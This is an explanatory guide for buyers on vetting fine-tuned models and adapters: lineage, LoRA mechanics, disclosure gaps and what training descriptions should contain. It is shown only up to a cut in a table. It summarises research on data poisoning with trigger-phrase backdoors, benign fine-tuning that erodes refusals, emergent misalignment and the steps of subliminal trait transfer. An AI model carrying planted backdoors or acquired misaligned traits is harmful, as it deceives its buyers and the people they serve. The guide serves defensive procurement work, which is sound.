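# Vendor due diligence for fine-tuned AI models and adapters: what to require about training data and evaluations

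## What a buyer of a fine-tuned model receives

Vendor due diligence for fine-tuned AI models means establishing, before an organisation buys or downloads such a model, where it came from, what the vendor trained it to do and whether the vendor's claims about it are true. This is necessary because most vendors start from a model that another organisation has built and released. Training a large model from scratch takes so many resources that only a few organisations do it (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). The vendor trains the released model further for a purpose such as reviewing contracts or writing code, and sells the result, often under a new name. The buyer may receive a complete model as a set of large files, or a small add-on file that works only with somebody else's model. Many buyers receive no file, only access over the internet to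 a model on the vendor's machines.

### The model and the ways to change it

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to the target. A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that holds the weights at one point in training. The base model is the checkpoint a vendor starts from. It may come straight from pretraining, the long first round of training on a very large body of text, or other people may already have trained it further.

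Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. The vendor can train the model on worked examples, each a prompt with the wanted answer, so that it learns to reproduce the answers. It can use preferences, which are sets of answers that people or software have ranked, and train the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Or it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A vendor that has used reinforcement learning may have almost no dataset to show a buyer, because the model learned from tasks and a scoring rule instead of example answers.

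Developers also make checkpoints by merging, quantisation and distillation. Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints, for instance by averaging them, and the result inherits properties from each. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for example 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning, and that the quantised file usually keeps the original's name. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, so much of the student's behaviour comes from a model whose weights it does not contain.

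A checkpoint's lineage is the full series of such steps that produced it, and it can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations.

### How an adapter works

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when the two run together. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*.

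Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. The layer multiplies its input x by W. Full fine-tuning changes the entries of W directly. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. The layer then computes

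Wx + BAx

which amounts to replacing W with W + BA. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and training then moves only A and B. A fixed factor, α/r, scales the BA term, and anyone who runs the adapter needs that factor too.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) weights, compared with d × k in the matrix itself, a comparison that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also sets out. The proportion is similar over a whole model. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised models for phones, puts a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, at 17.4 million weights in a 35-megabyte file. Hu and colleagues adapted only some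 of the matrices in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

File size is a poor guide to how much an adapter changes. The product BA has the same 4,096 by 4,096 shape as W and can alter all 16.8 million entries. Low rank restricts the pattern of the alterations, but LoRA still did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the models that Hu and colleagues tested. A security team's approval of a base model therefore does not cover the same model with an adapter applied. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, OWASP's guidance on supply-chain risks for language models, lists malicious adapters as a way to compromise a sound base model. It also notes that popular serving software lets an operator download an adapter and apply it to a model already in use.

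The vendor can also merge the adapter into the base model by computing W + BA once and saving the result as a full checkpoint. Hu and colleagues count this among the method's advantages, since it removes the extra computation at run time. The buyer then has a full-size model file in which the adapter is no longer visibly separate. Anyone with the exact base model can subtract its weights to recover BA, which is one practical reason to ask for the base by name and version.

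### One adapter, one base

BA is a correction to a particular W and has no defined meaning when added to any other matrix. The mismatch is sometimes obvious, as in an upgrade described in *Heirloom*, where the new base has fewer layers, different matrices inside them and another vocabulary, so the old adapter cannot be attached. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) addresses the same limitation with a proposed way to convert an adapter for a different model family without retraining. A buyer who receives a converted adapter should ask for test results on the new base, since the old results are for a different system.

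The mismatch is harder to notice when the shapes agree, because the software then loads the adapter and runs without an error or any other warning. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on four bodies of text in turn, from biomedical papers to news. They then attached an adapter made for the original model to each of the four resulting versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, every new pairing scored below the original one, though still above the models without an adapter. In another experiment, on a text-classification task, a plain sum of the base's update and the old adapter reached 35.6% accuracy, while a sum with adjusted proportions reached 77.2%. The loss from a wrong pairing can therefore be mild or severe.

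"Built on Llama" is therefore too vague a description for a buyer of an adapter, as is a model name without a version. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no dependency specification records the pairing between an adapter and its base model, and no installation tool enforces it the way such tools routinely do for software libraries.

### What reading the file does not reveal

A buyer of ordinary software can, in principle, ask for the source code, read it to see what the program does, and rebuild it to confirm that it matches the product. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with what they call trained artifacts. Anyone who has a checkpoint can read every number in it and learn how many layers the model has and how large they are or, for a separate adapter, its rank and which matrices the vendor changed. But the buyer cannot tell from the numbers which texts produced them or what the vendor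 intended. Suppose one vendor trains an adapter to summarise invoices, and another trains one to summarise invoices and also to praise a certain supplier whenever a particular phrase appears (a backdoor, meaning behaviour that only a specific trigger brings out). The buyer would see two files of the same shape containing different numbers.

Rebuilding the model does not help much either, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights. The order in which the processors add rounded numbers varies, and the small differences accumulate. A matching hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, confirms that the buyer has the file the vendor meant to send, but does not show how the vendor made it. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record kept during training is the only authoritative account of a checkpoint's origin, and that nobody can reconstruct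 it afterwards. A vendor that kept no such record therefore cannot supply one later, even if the contract requires it.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that others can download, run and usually fine-tune it. The developer may not have published the training data or the code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, counts an AI model as open source only if its developer provides sufficiently detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face and found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025. The sample was 2,875 popular models, and small text-classification models dominated the earlier period, so part of the fall probably reflects a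 change in what people download. Still, someone who picks a popular open model today will probably get the weights without the training data.

### From base developer to buyer

A model commonly passes through two or more organisations between the one that pretrains it and the one that uses it, and each has first-hand knowledge of only its own step.

| Link in the chain | What it does | What it knows at first hand | What it takes on trust |
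|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Pretrains a model and releases it | Its data, filtering, training and tests | What others later do with the model |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the base further or makes an adapter | Its own examples, rewards and discarded versions | The base developer's data and methods |
| Repackager, reseller or host | Quantises, converts, sells or runs the model | Which file actually runs, and with what settings | Both rounds of training |
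| Buyer | Puts the model to work | Its own use, inputs and the outputs | Everything above |

Buyers can easily overlook repackagers, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a new layer of intermediaries. In the latest year of the Longpre data, three groups that mainly convert other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads. If the buyer has only online access, the host can replace the checkpoint without notice, and the buyer cannot go back to the old one.

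In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 with strong benchmark results but did not mention a base model. *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, in Financial Express, reports that a developer who inspected responses from Cursor's service found an internal model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". The name suggested that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with added reinforcement learning. Cursor confirmed this, and one of its vice presidents said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Cursor had its commercial licence through the hosting company Fireworks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Customers had a product name and some scores, but not Moonshot's knowledge of how it had trained Kimi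 or Cursor's knowledge of what it had added.

Moonshot had authorised the arrangement, and neither report suggests that the model was unsafe, but the identity of the base model still mattered. Mint reported in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* that by November two committees of the US House of Representatives were recommending a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts, and that Cursor had told the committees it would explore phasing such models out. To comply with such a ban, a contractor would need to know which base model a product uses, and a benchmark table does not identify it.

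Some vendors conceal information about their products, and many could not give a full account even if they wanted to. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), written by lawyers, reports that vendors are often unwilling or unable to list the open-source and AI components in their products. Buyers are aware of the gap. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants said they had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, though the survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations.

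### Process disclosure and behavioural evidence

A buyer can learn about a fine-tuned model from process disclosure and behavioural evidence. Process disclosure is the vendor's account of how the model was made, covering its lineage, data, training method and filtering. Behavioural evidence, which includes benchmark results, comes from running the model on inputs and scoring the outputs. A buyer with access to the model can generate this evidence without the vendor's help, but only about the inputs it thinks to try. Process disclosure can cover things the tests missed, but it has to come from the people who trained the model, and the buyer cannot check their account by repeating the training run.

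Each also affects the worth of the other. A score depends on the evaluation harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the test. It also depends on whether the training data included the test questions or close copies of them. This problem, called contamination, occurs in the training process, so a buyer who has only the score has little way of knowing about it.

Several standard documents contain this information. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits, so it includes both process disclosure and behavioural evidence. A datasheet describes what is in a dataset, how its makers collected it and what biases they know of. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product, modelled on the software bill of materials that many procurement teams already request. The software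 version is not a substitute because, according to Legal 500, it often omits the models inside a product.

The model card is the document a buyer is most likely to see, and it often contains little information. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. A descendant model's card tended to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, even though the descendant has more history to document. OWASP adds that a card does not guarantee a model's origin. A buyer who wants that guarantee would need an attestation, which is a signed statement that a file came from a named party or a recorded process.

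Cesarano and Monperrus note that model cards, dataset documentation and the proposed AI bills of materials each describe a single item and do not connect the items into a lineage. A buyer can therefore receive an accurate card for the adapter and an accurate datasheet for the fine-tuning data, but no account of the base model that supplies about 99% of the weights.

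## Why unexplained fine-tuning is a warning sign

A buyer who receives a fine-tuned model with no process disclosure has to decide how much the omission matters. The argument for treating it as a warning sign has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning can change far more than the task the vendor advertises.
2. A vendor whose training was sound can explain it cheaply.
3. Sound vendors therefore tend to explain and vendors with a problem tend not to, so silence tells the buyer something.

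Experiments support the claim about side effects well. The claim about cost holds for some questions but not others, and it also depends on whether the vendor has to answer publicly. How much a buyer can infer from a vendor's silence depends on whether the claim about cost holds.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Most developers of chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or malicious software. A vendor that fine-tunes such a model to summarise invoices has no reason to change the refusals and may assume that they survive. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated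 every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of instructions that drew a 5.

The training data were public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and each model went through them once.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
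| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before every conversation. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rates may have risen because new training overwrote the model's safety training, or because training for helpfulness conflicted with refusal. Training settings also affected the result, with larger adjustments per step and smaller batches generally doing more damage. The damage varied by type of request, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. A buyer who tries only a few requests of one kind could therefore miss it.

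Adding safety examples to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 examples of refusals into the dataset, the rate after training was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. A vendor's statement that it included safety data therefore doesn't show that the precaution worked.

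Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. In another experiment, the researchers wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on the persona of an absolutely obedient agent and carries out innocent requests. None contained toxic language, and no moderation tool they tried flagged any of them. After ten passes through these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate under the same persona rose from 0% to 87.3%. A clean toxicity scan is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe to train on.

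These models are now old, but researchers still find the effect in newer ones. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) covers four models from Meta, Mistral and Google, fine-tuned on film reviews, school mathematics and news classification. It uses the loss of safety under ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline a remedy has to beat. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples caused a severe loss of safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take audio input, the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. But the researchers picked the harmless recordings with a proximity filter, so that figure is closer to a worst case than to what a typical vendor would get.

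How often this happens in models on the market is much less clear. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes nearest to the buyer's situation because it examines fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face. It describes reuse of such models without repeating the original safety work as a supply-chain risk. But its sample of 14 hand-picked models deliberately included some whose makers had removed the refusals on purpose, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for commercial products.

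The loss of refusals also matters more in a public chatbot, which will receive harmful requests, than in an internal tool that processes only invoices and may never receive one. The finding still matters to the buyer of the invoice tool because fine-tuning changed a property that nobody meant to change, and a test of invoice summaries would not have detected it.

### Narrow bad training can spread

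A model is misaligned when it pursues or recommends things its developers and users would not want, for example by giving harmful advice. *Emergent misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions. A model fine-tuned only on insecure code could endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, which found the same effect across model families and sizes, and with bad medical, financial or risk-taking advice in place of code.

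Askin and colleagues also measured which subjects and tasks the misbehaviour spreads to. They built 12 narrow datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts with misaligned answers. They trained LoRA adapters for models with 7 to 14 billion weights, each on one dataset, and tested every model on all 12 combinations and on 240 further prompts covering 29 subjects. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense.

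The misbehaviour spread widely, but more consistently across subjects than across tasks. A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others too, while the spread from one task to another varied a good deal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. Buyers can therefore better predict where trouble may appear from the task a vendor trained on than from the subject matter.

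There are two reasons to be less worried. First, Askin and colleagues trained on datasets that consisted entirely of bad answers, which few honest vendors would do. A vendor that gathers code from public sites will probably collect some insecure code, but the experiment does not establish what effect a small share of it has. Second, the damage was easy to undo. Further training on good answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations brought the rate close to zero. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a vendor that knows what it trained on is more likely to look.

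### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Many vendors use another model to write their training examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal learning*, found that this can transfer traits which appear nowhere in the text. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and set out its steps:

1. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
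2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers.
3. The experimenter fine-tunes a student model on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal, and the student names cats far more often than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues reported that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way, through numbers, code or written-out reasoning. Askin and colleagues tested this with more ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before any fine-tuning, and the deliberately misaligned teachers did so 83.3% of the time. The researchers had the teachers answer harmless questions, used an automatic filter to remove misaligned answers, and trained students on the rest. These students gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time. Students trained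 on the teachers' answers to mathematics problems did so only 25.6% of the time, although that dataset was more than six times as large.

The result held even when the teacher wrote none of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each piece of the text. Students trained this way on the harmless questions reached 67.2%. Even if a vendor disclosed all the text in such a training set, the buyer would find no trace of the cause in it. The name of the teacher model would at least point to the cause.

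Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. In their experiments, it was strongest at middling adapter ranks and faded at low and high ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt and a rank-32 adapter. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

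That is less reassuring for buyers of adapters, since most adapters use LoRA. The dependence on the prompt also means that a buyer who tests under one system prompt and deploys under another could see a trait only after deployment. In the Llama 3.1 family, Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences, while Askin and colleagues found substantial transfer of misalignment. This may be because Nief and colleagues used bare numbers from a teacher acting under an instruction, while Askin and colleagues used full answers from a teacher whose weights they had altered. On present evidence, ordinary text from a bad teacher seems a more serious route for transferring traits than number lists. Askin and colleagues also started teacher and student from the same model, so their figures do not cover a vendor that distils from an unrelated one.

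### A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor

An outsider can also poison the training data by deliberately adding examples that teach a model harmful behaviour, often a backdoor. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each had normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

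Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what vendors do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed the request. Whether the attack succeeded depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks as a model trained without poisoned examples.

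The percentage of training data a vendor has reviewed is poor assurance. A vendor that has reviewed 99.9% of a dataset of 100,000 examples has left 100 unreviewed, and Qi and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to put a working backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. Knowing who could add examples is more useful. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that few people have studied how practical this would be.

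The researchers acknowledge that their pretraining experiments do not establish whether a backdoor planted at that stage would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Fine-tuning happens later, so a model backdoored at that stage may get no further training before it reaches the buyer.

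### What an explanation costs a sound vendor

These experiments suggest that a useful explanation can be short. Refusal rates before and after training would reveal the damage that Qi and colleagues found. Because of emergent misalignment, a buyer needs to know the origin and quality of the example answers, and because of subliminal learning, it needs the names of any models that wrote or scored them. To assess the risk of poisoning, it needs to know who could contribute data. A vendor that kept records can provide all of this from its own files, and is better placed to do so than anyone else. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing damage from fine-tuning, says the developer who did the fine-tuning is best positioned to do both. It does not establish whether its repair advice works on someone else's checkpoint when the training logs are missing.

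Vendors nonetheless have reasons for saying little, and some are good. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people at AI vendors and ten in the public sector about the AI FactSheet, a disclosure form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, wrote the form for agencies that buy AI products. The form has 23 open questions, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed copies.

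Vendors repeatedly cited trade secrecy, counting their fine-tuning approaches, prompts and internal rules of thumb among their main competitive assets. One said he would leave out "our methods... that's our edge". Vendors also feared that public-records laws would put anything they wrote for a government agency into a competitor's hands. The concern is credible for a training recipe but much less so for a refusal rate or the name of a teacher model. A confidentiality agreement deals with most of it when the buyer is a private company, but a public agency may not be free to promise confidentiality.

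Copyright exposure is harder to deal with. The sums involved can be large. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic. A vendor that doubts its right to some of its data may not want to list its sources anywhere, even under a confidentiality agreement, because a court can still order disclosure. The model may behave well, but silence for this reason is still evidence of a legal risk, which the buyer also has reason to care about.

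Some vendors cannot answer because their suppliers have told them nothing. Those who build on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they had no access to the pretraining data or the licensing arrangements behind them. In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects on which large developers disclose least. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 points out of 100 overall. Many fine-tuners start from those companies' models and can say little about what went into them. This excuses a vendor from describing the base developer's work, but the vendor should still be able to answer questions about its own examples, rewards and tests without referring the buyer to its supplier.

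A vendor may also have lost its records or never kept any. There is little direct evidence of this. Kuehnert and colleagues list vendors' limited visibility into their own systems among the constraints on disclosure, which could mean that records were missing or that the person filling in the form could not reach them. Three of the nine vendor interviewees worked at organisations of ten people or fewer, where informal record-keeping would not be surprising. A vendor without records cannot explain its model. The model may still be sound, but neither the vendor nor the buyer can show this from the model's history.

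Vendors often say little about fine-tuning simply because buyers do not press for answers. Several vendors saw the FactSheet mainly as advertising, and a finance specialist in a city government told the researchers that how the AI worked did not matter as long as it solved the problem. Vendors have little reason to describe training data in detail for such buyers.

Other companies have shown that disclosure is commercially possible. In the Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, and the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose procurement teams may well ask more questions than consumers do. A sound vendor can therefore usually explain its own part of the training to one serious buyer in confidence. It often cannot reasonably do so in public, and it may be unable to explain anything that happened before it received the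 base model.

### How common silence is

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed FactSheets submitted by October 2025. Two researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, to score them on three levels, from minimal to substantive disclosure. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score, 10 the middle one and 7 the highest. In typical low-scoring answers, vendors referred to "proprietary methods" of collection or to "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Even vendors in the middle group rarely explained how they had obtained their data or whom it represented.

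Performance results were about as scarce. Vendors gave none on 21 forms, 18 of which mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available test set. Vendors did better at describing what their products were for, and 16 forms received the top score on that subject. This fits the idea that many vendors treated the form as marketing material.

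The sample is small and covers AI products sold to American local governments. Some of these products may contain no fine-tuned language model. The vendors also chose to take part, so vendors outside the coalition could well disclose less. Kuehnert and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to the conditions vendors write under, including legal risk, competition and missing information from suppliers, and warn against treating the gaps simply as non-compliance.

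Many developers of base models also disclose little. Wan and colleagues scored 13 large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from rewriting many of the indicators and assessing a different set of companies, but some came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM. Their index does not cover small vendors of fine-tuned models, but it does cover many of the companies that supply their base models.

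A blank answer about training data is therefore normal, so it does little to help a buyer tell good vendors from bad ones.

### How far silence should move a buyer's estimate

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. It gives the probability of a problem after the buyer has seen some evidence, here a vendor's silence. Let p be the share of vendors whose models have a serious hidden problem, a the share of those vendors that stay silent, and b the share of sound vendors that stay silent. Then

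probability of a problem, given silence = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that p is 5% and a is 90%. Both figures are invented, because nobody has measured either. For b, the FactSheet study offers a rough value for a public form: 22 of 39, or 56%. (The 56% covers all the vendors in the study, but if only 5% of them have a serious problem, the rate among the sound ones is almost the same.)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 vendors have a problem. On a public form, 45 of those 50 are silent, and so are 532 of the 950 sound vendors. Of the 577 silent vendors, 45 have a problem, or about 8%. Silence has raised the estimate from 5% to 8%, which would hardly justify rejecting a product.

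Now suppose the buyer offers a confidentiality agreement and asks specific questions about the vendor's own training, and only 10% of sound vendors still refuse (this figure is also invented). The same 45 problem vendors refuse, along with 95 sound ones, so about 32% of the 140 vendors that refuse have a problem.

The difference comes entirely from how sound vendors behave. Problem vendors are silent 90% of the time in both cases, while sound vendors are silent 56% of the time on the public form and 10% under the agreement. This makes a problem vendor 1.6 times as likely as a sound one to be silent on the form, and 9 times as likely under the agreement. A buyer can therefore make silence more informative by removing the good reasons for it before asking. Even then, a refusal does not prove a problem, since about two in three of the refusing vendors in this example are sound.

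The starting rate matters a great deal, and a buyer may have grounds to set it higher or lower than 5%.

| Assumed share of vendors with a serious hidden problem | After silence on a public form | After refusal under a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 5% | 8% | 32% |
| 20% | 29% | 69% |

The most questionable assumption is that 90% of problem vendors refuse to answer. That makes sense for vendors that know about their problem, but the experiments on harmless fine-tuning describe damage that a vendor could cause without noticing. A vendor that believes its model is fine will answer questions as readily as any other. Suppose that half of the problem vendors are unaware and refuse only 10% of the time, while the other half refuse 90% of the time. Problem vendors then refuse 50% of the time overall, and a refusal under the agreement raises the estimate from 5% to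 about 21% instead of 32%. If every problem vendor were unaware, the estimate would stay at 5% after a refusal.

An answer is also evidence. With the original figures, 855 sound vendors and 5 problem vendors answer under the agreement, so a vendor that answers has about a 0.6% chance of being a problem vendor. If half of the problem vendors answer, because they don't know about the problem or are willing to lie about it, that chance rises to about 3%. Buyers therefore gain much more from asking if they can check some of what the vendor says than if they take every account at face value.

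### Malice, carelessness and risk nobody has assessed

A single probability also combines situations that call for different responses from the buyer.

Malice means that the vendor, or someone working for it, knowingly hides a harmful property. A backdoor is the clearest case. Asking the vendor more questions does little good here, because a vendor willing to plant a backdoor would also invent a dataset. The buyer has to rely on evidence that the vendor does not control. Concealment alone, such as Cursor's silence about the base model of Composer 2, does not establish malice.

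Carelessness means the vendor could have known about a problem but did not look. It is probably more common than malice, because ordinary training easily weakens refusals and vendors gain little from sabotaging their customers. The FactSheets contain likely examples. Some vendors left governance questions blank, supplied broken links, or wrote that their processes were still in progress. Follow-up questions are useful with a careless vendor. If it still has the base model, it can run the missing refusal test on both checkpoints and report the difference. A vendor that never recorded where its training examples came from cannot fill that gap for the current model, though it can keep better records for the next one.

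When a vendor leaves a question unanswered, the buyer can learn a good deal by asking whether the vendor is withholding the information, did not record it or never ran the test. How the buyer asks affects the answer. A privacy specialist at a city agency told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor that gave an imperfect but genuine answer because it did not feel the agency was trying to catch it out. If a buyer rejects vendors for any gap they admit, vendors learn to write vaguer answers.

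There are also risks that nobody in the chain has assessed. A competent fine-tuner may have kept good records and tested its model, yet not know whether the base developer's data contained 250 poisoned documents, or whether the model that wrote its examples had an unwanted trait. Its truthful answer is "we do not know". Vendors with sound models and vendors with affected ones would give that answer equally often, so by the arithmetic above it should neither raise nor lower the buyer's estimate of the risk. The buyer still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for the work the model will do.

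## What a description of the training should contain

A vendor can describe its training without telling the buyer anything useful. To be trustworthy, a description must be specific enough to be proved wrong, cover one exact checkpoint, and list what it omits.

### Three tests of a description

A description of the training data should be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. If a vendor writes "We trained on 11,200 clauses from public company filings dated 2015 to 2024", a buyer can hold the vendor to the number, the source and the dates. A buyer can't do this with "We trained on high-quality legal data", because nothing anyone could discover about the dataset would contradict it.

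Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, built a scale along these lines and applied it to the documentation of 26 models that generate code. For each of 20 subjects, such as licensing or privacy, a language model answered five questions about a document:

1. Does it mention the subject at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that someone considered the subject?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
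4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something an outsider can check, such as a link, an identifier or a figure?

The score is the number of yes answers before the first no. "We take privacy seriously" would score 1. A vendor could score 5 by naming its filtering program and version, and reporting how many names the program missed in a hand check. Human annotators gave the same score as the language model in about 76% of cases, so the scale leaves some room for judgement. It also measures only the strength of the disclosure, so a vendor could in principle score 5 for privacy by documenting in detail that it trained on medical records without permission.

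Precise facts are of little use if they describe another model. BigCode, which made the StarCoder models, describes two datasets on one organisation page. The first, used for StarCoder, contains only permissively licensed code, while the second, used for StarCoder2, also includes code with no licence. The language model in the *ES-Trace* audit cited the second dataset as evidence about StarCoder's licensing, and a hurried buyer could easily make the same mistake. Xu, Wang and Tan also found links on two older Qwen model cards that now lead to pages about Qwen3. A vendor can prevent most such mix-ups by dating the description and putting the checkpoint's hash at the top.

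An empty field is hard to interpret. Hugging Face provides a field for carbon emissions, which was empty on all 26 cards, although the technical papers for some of the models gave figures. When the researchers also read the documents linked from the cards, the mean score rose from 1.77 to 2.82 out of 5. The vendor should therefore fill every field with an answer, a reference to the passage that contains it, or "not done", "not recorded", "not known" or "withheld", with a reason.

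### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | What an adequate entry contains | The buyer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, name, exact version, file hash and licence | Whose model is this, and may we use it? |
| Later training and merges | Every step after the base, in order, with the method and any merged checkpoints | What else has changed the weights? |
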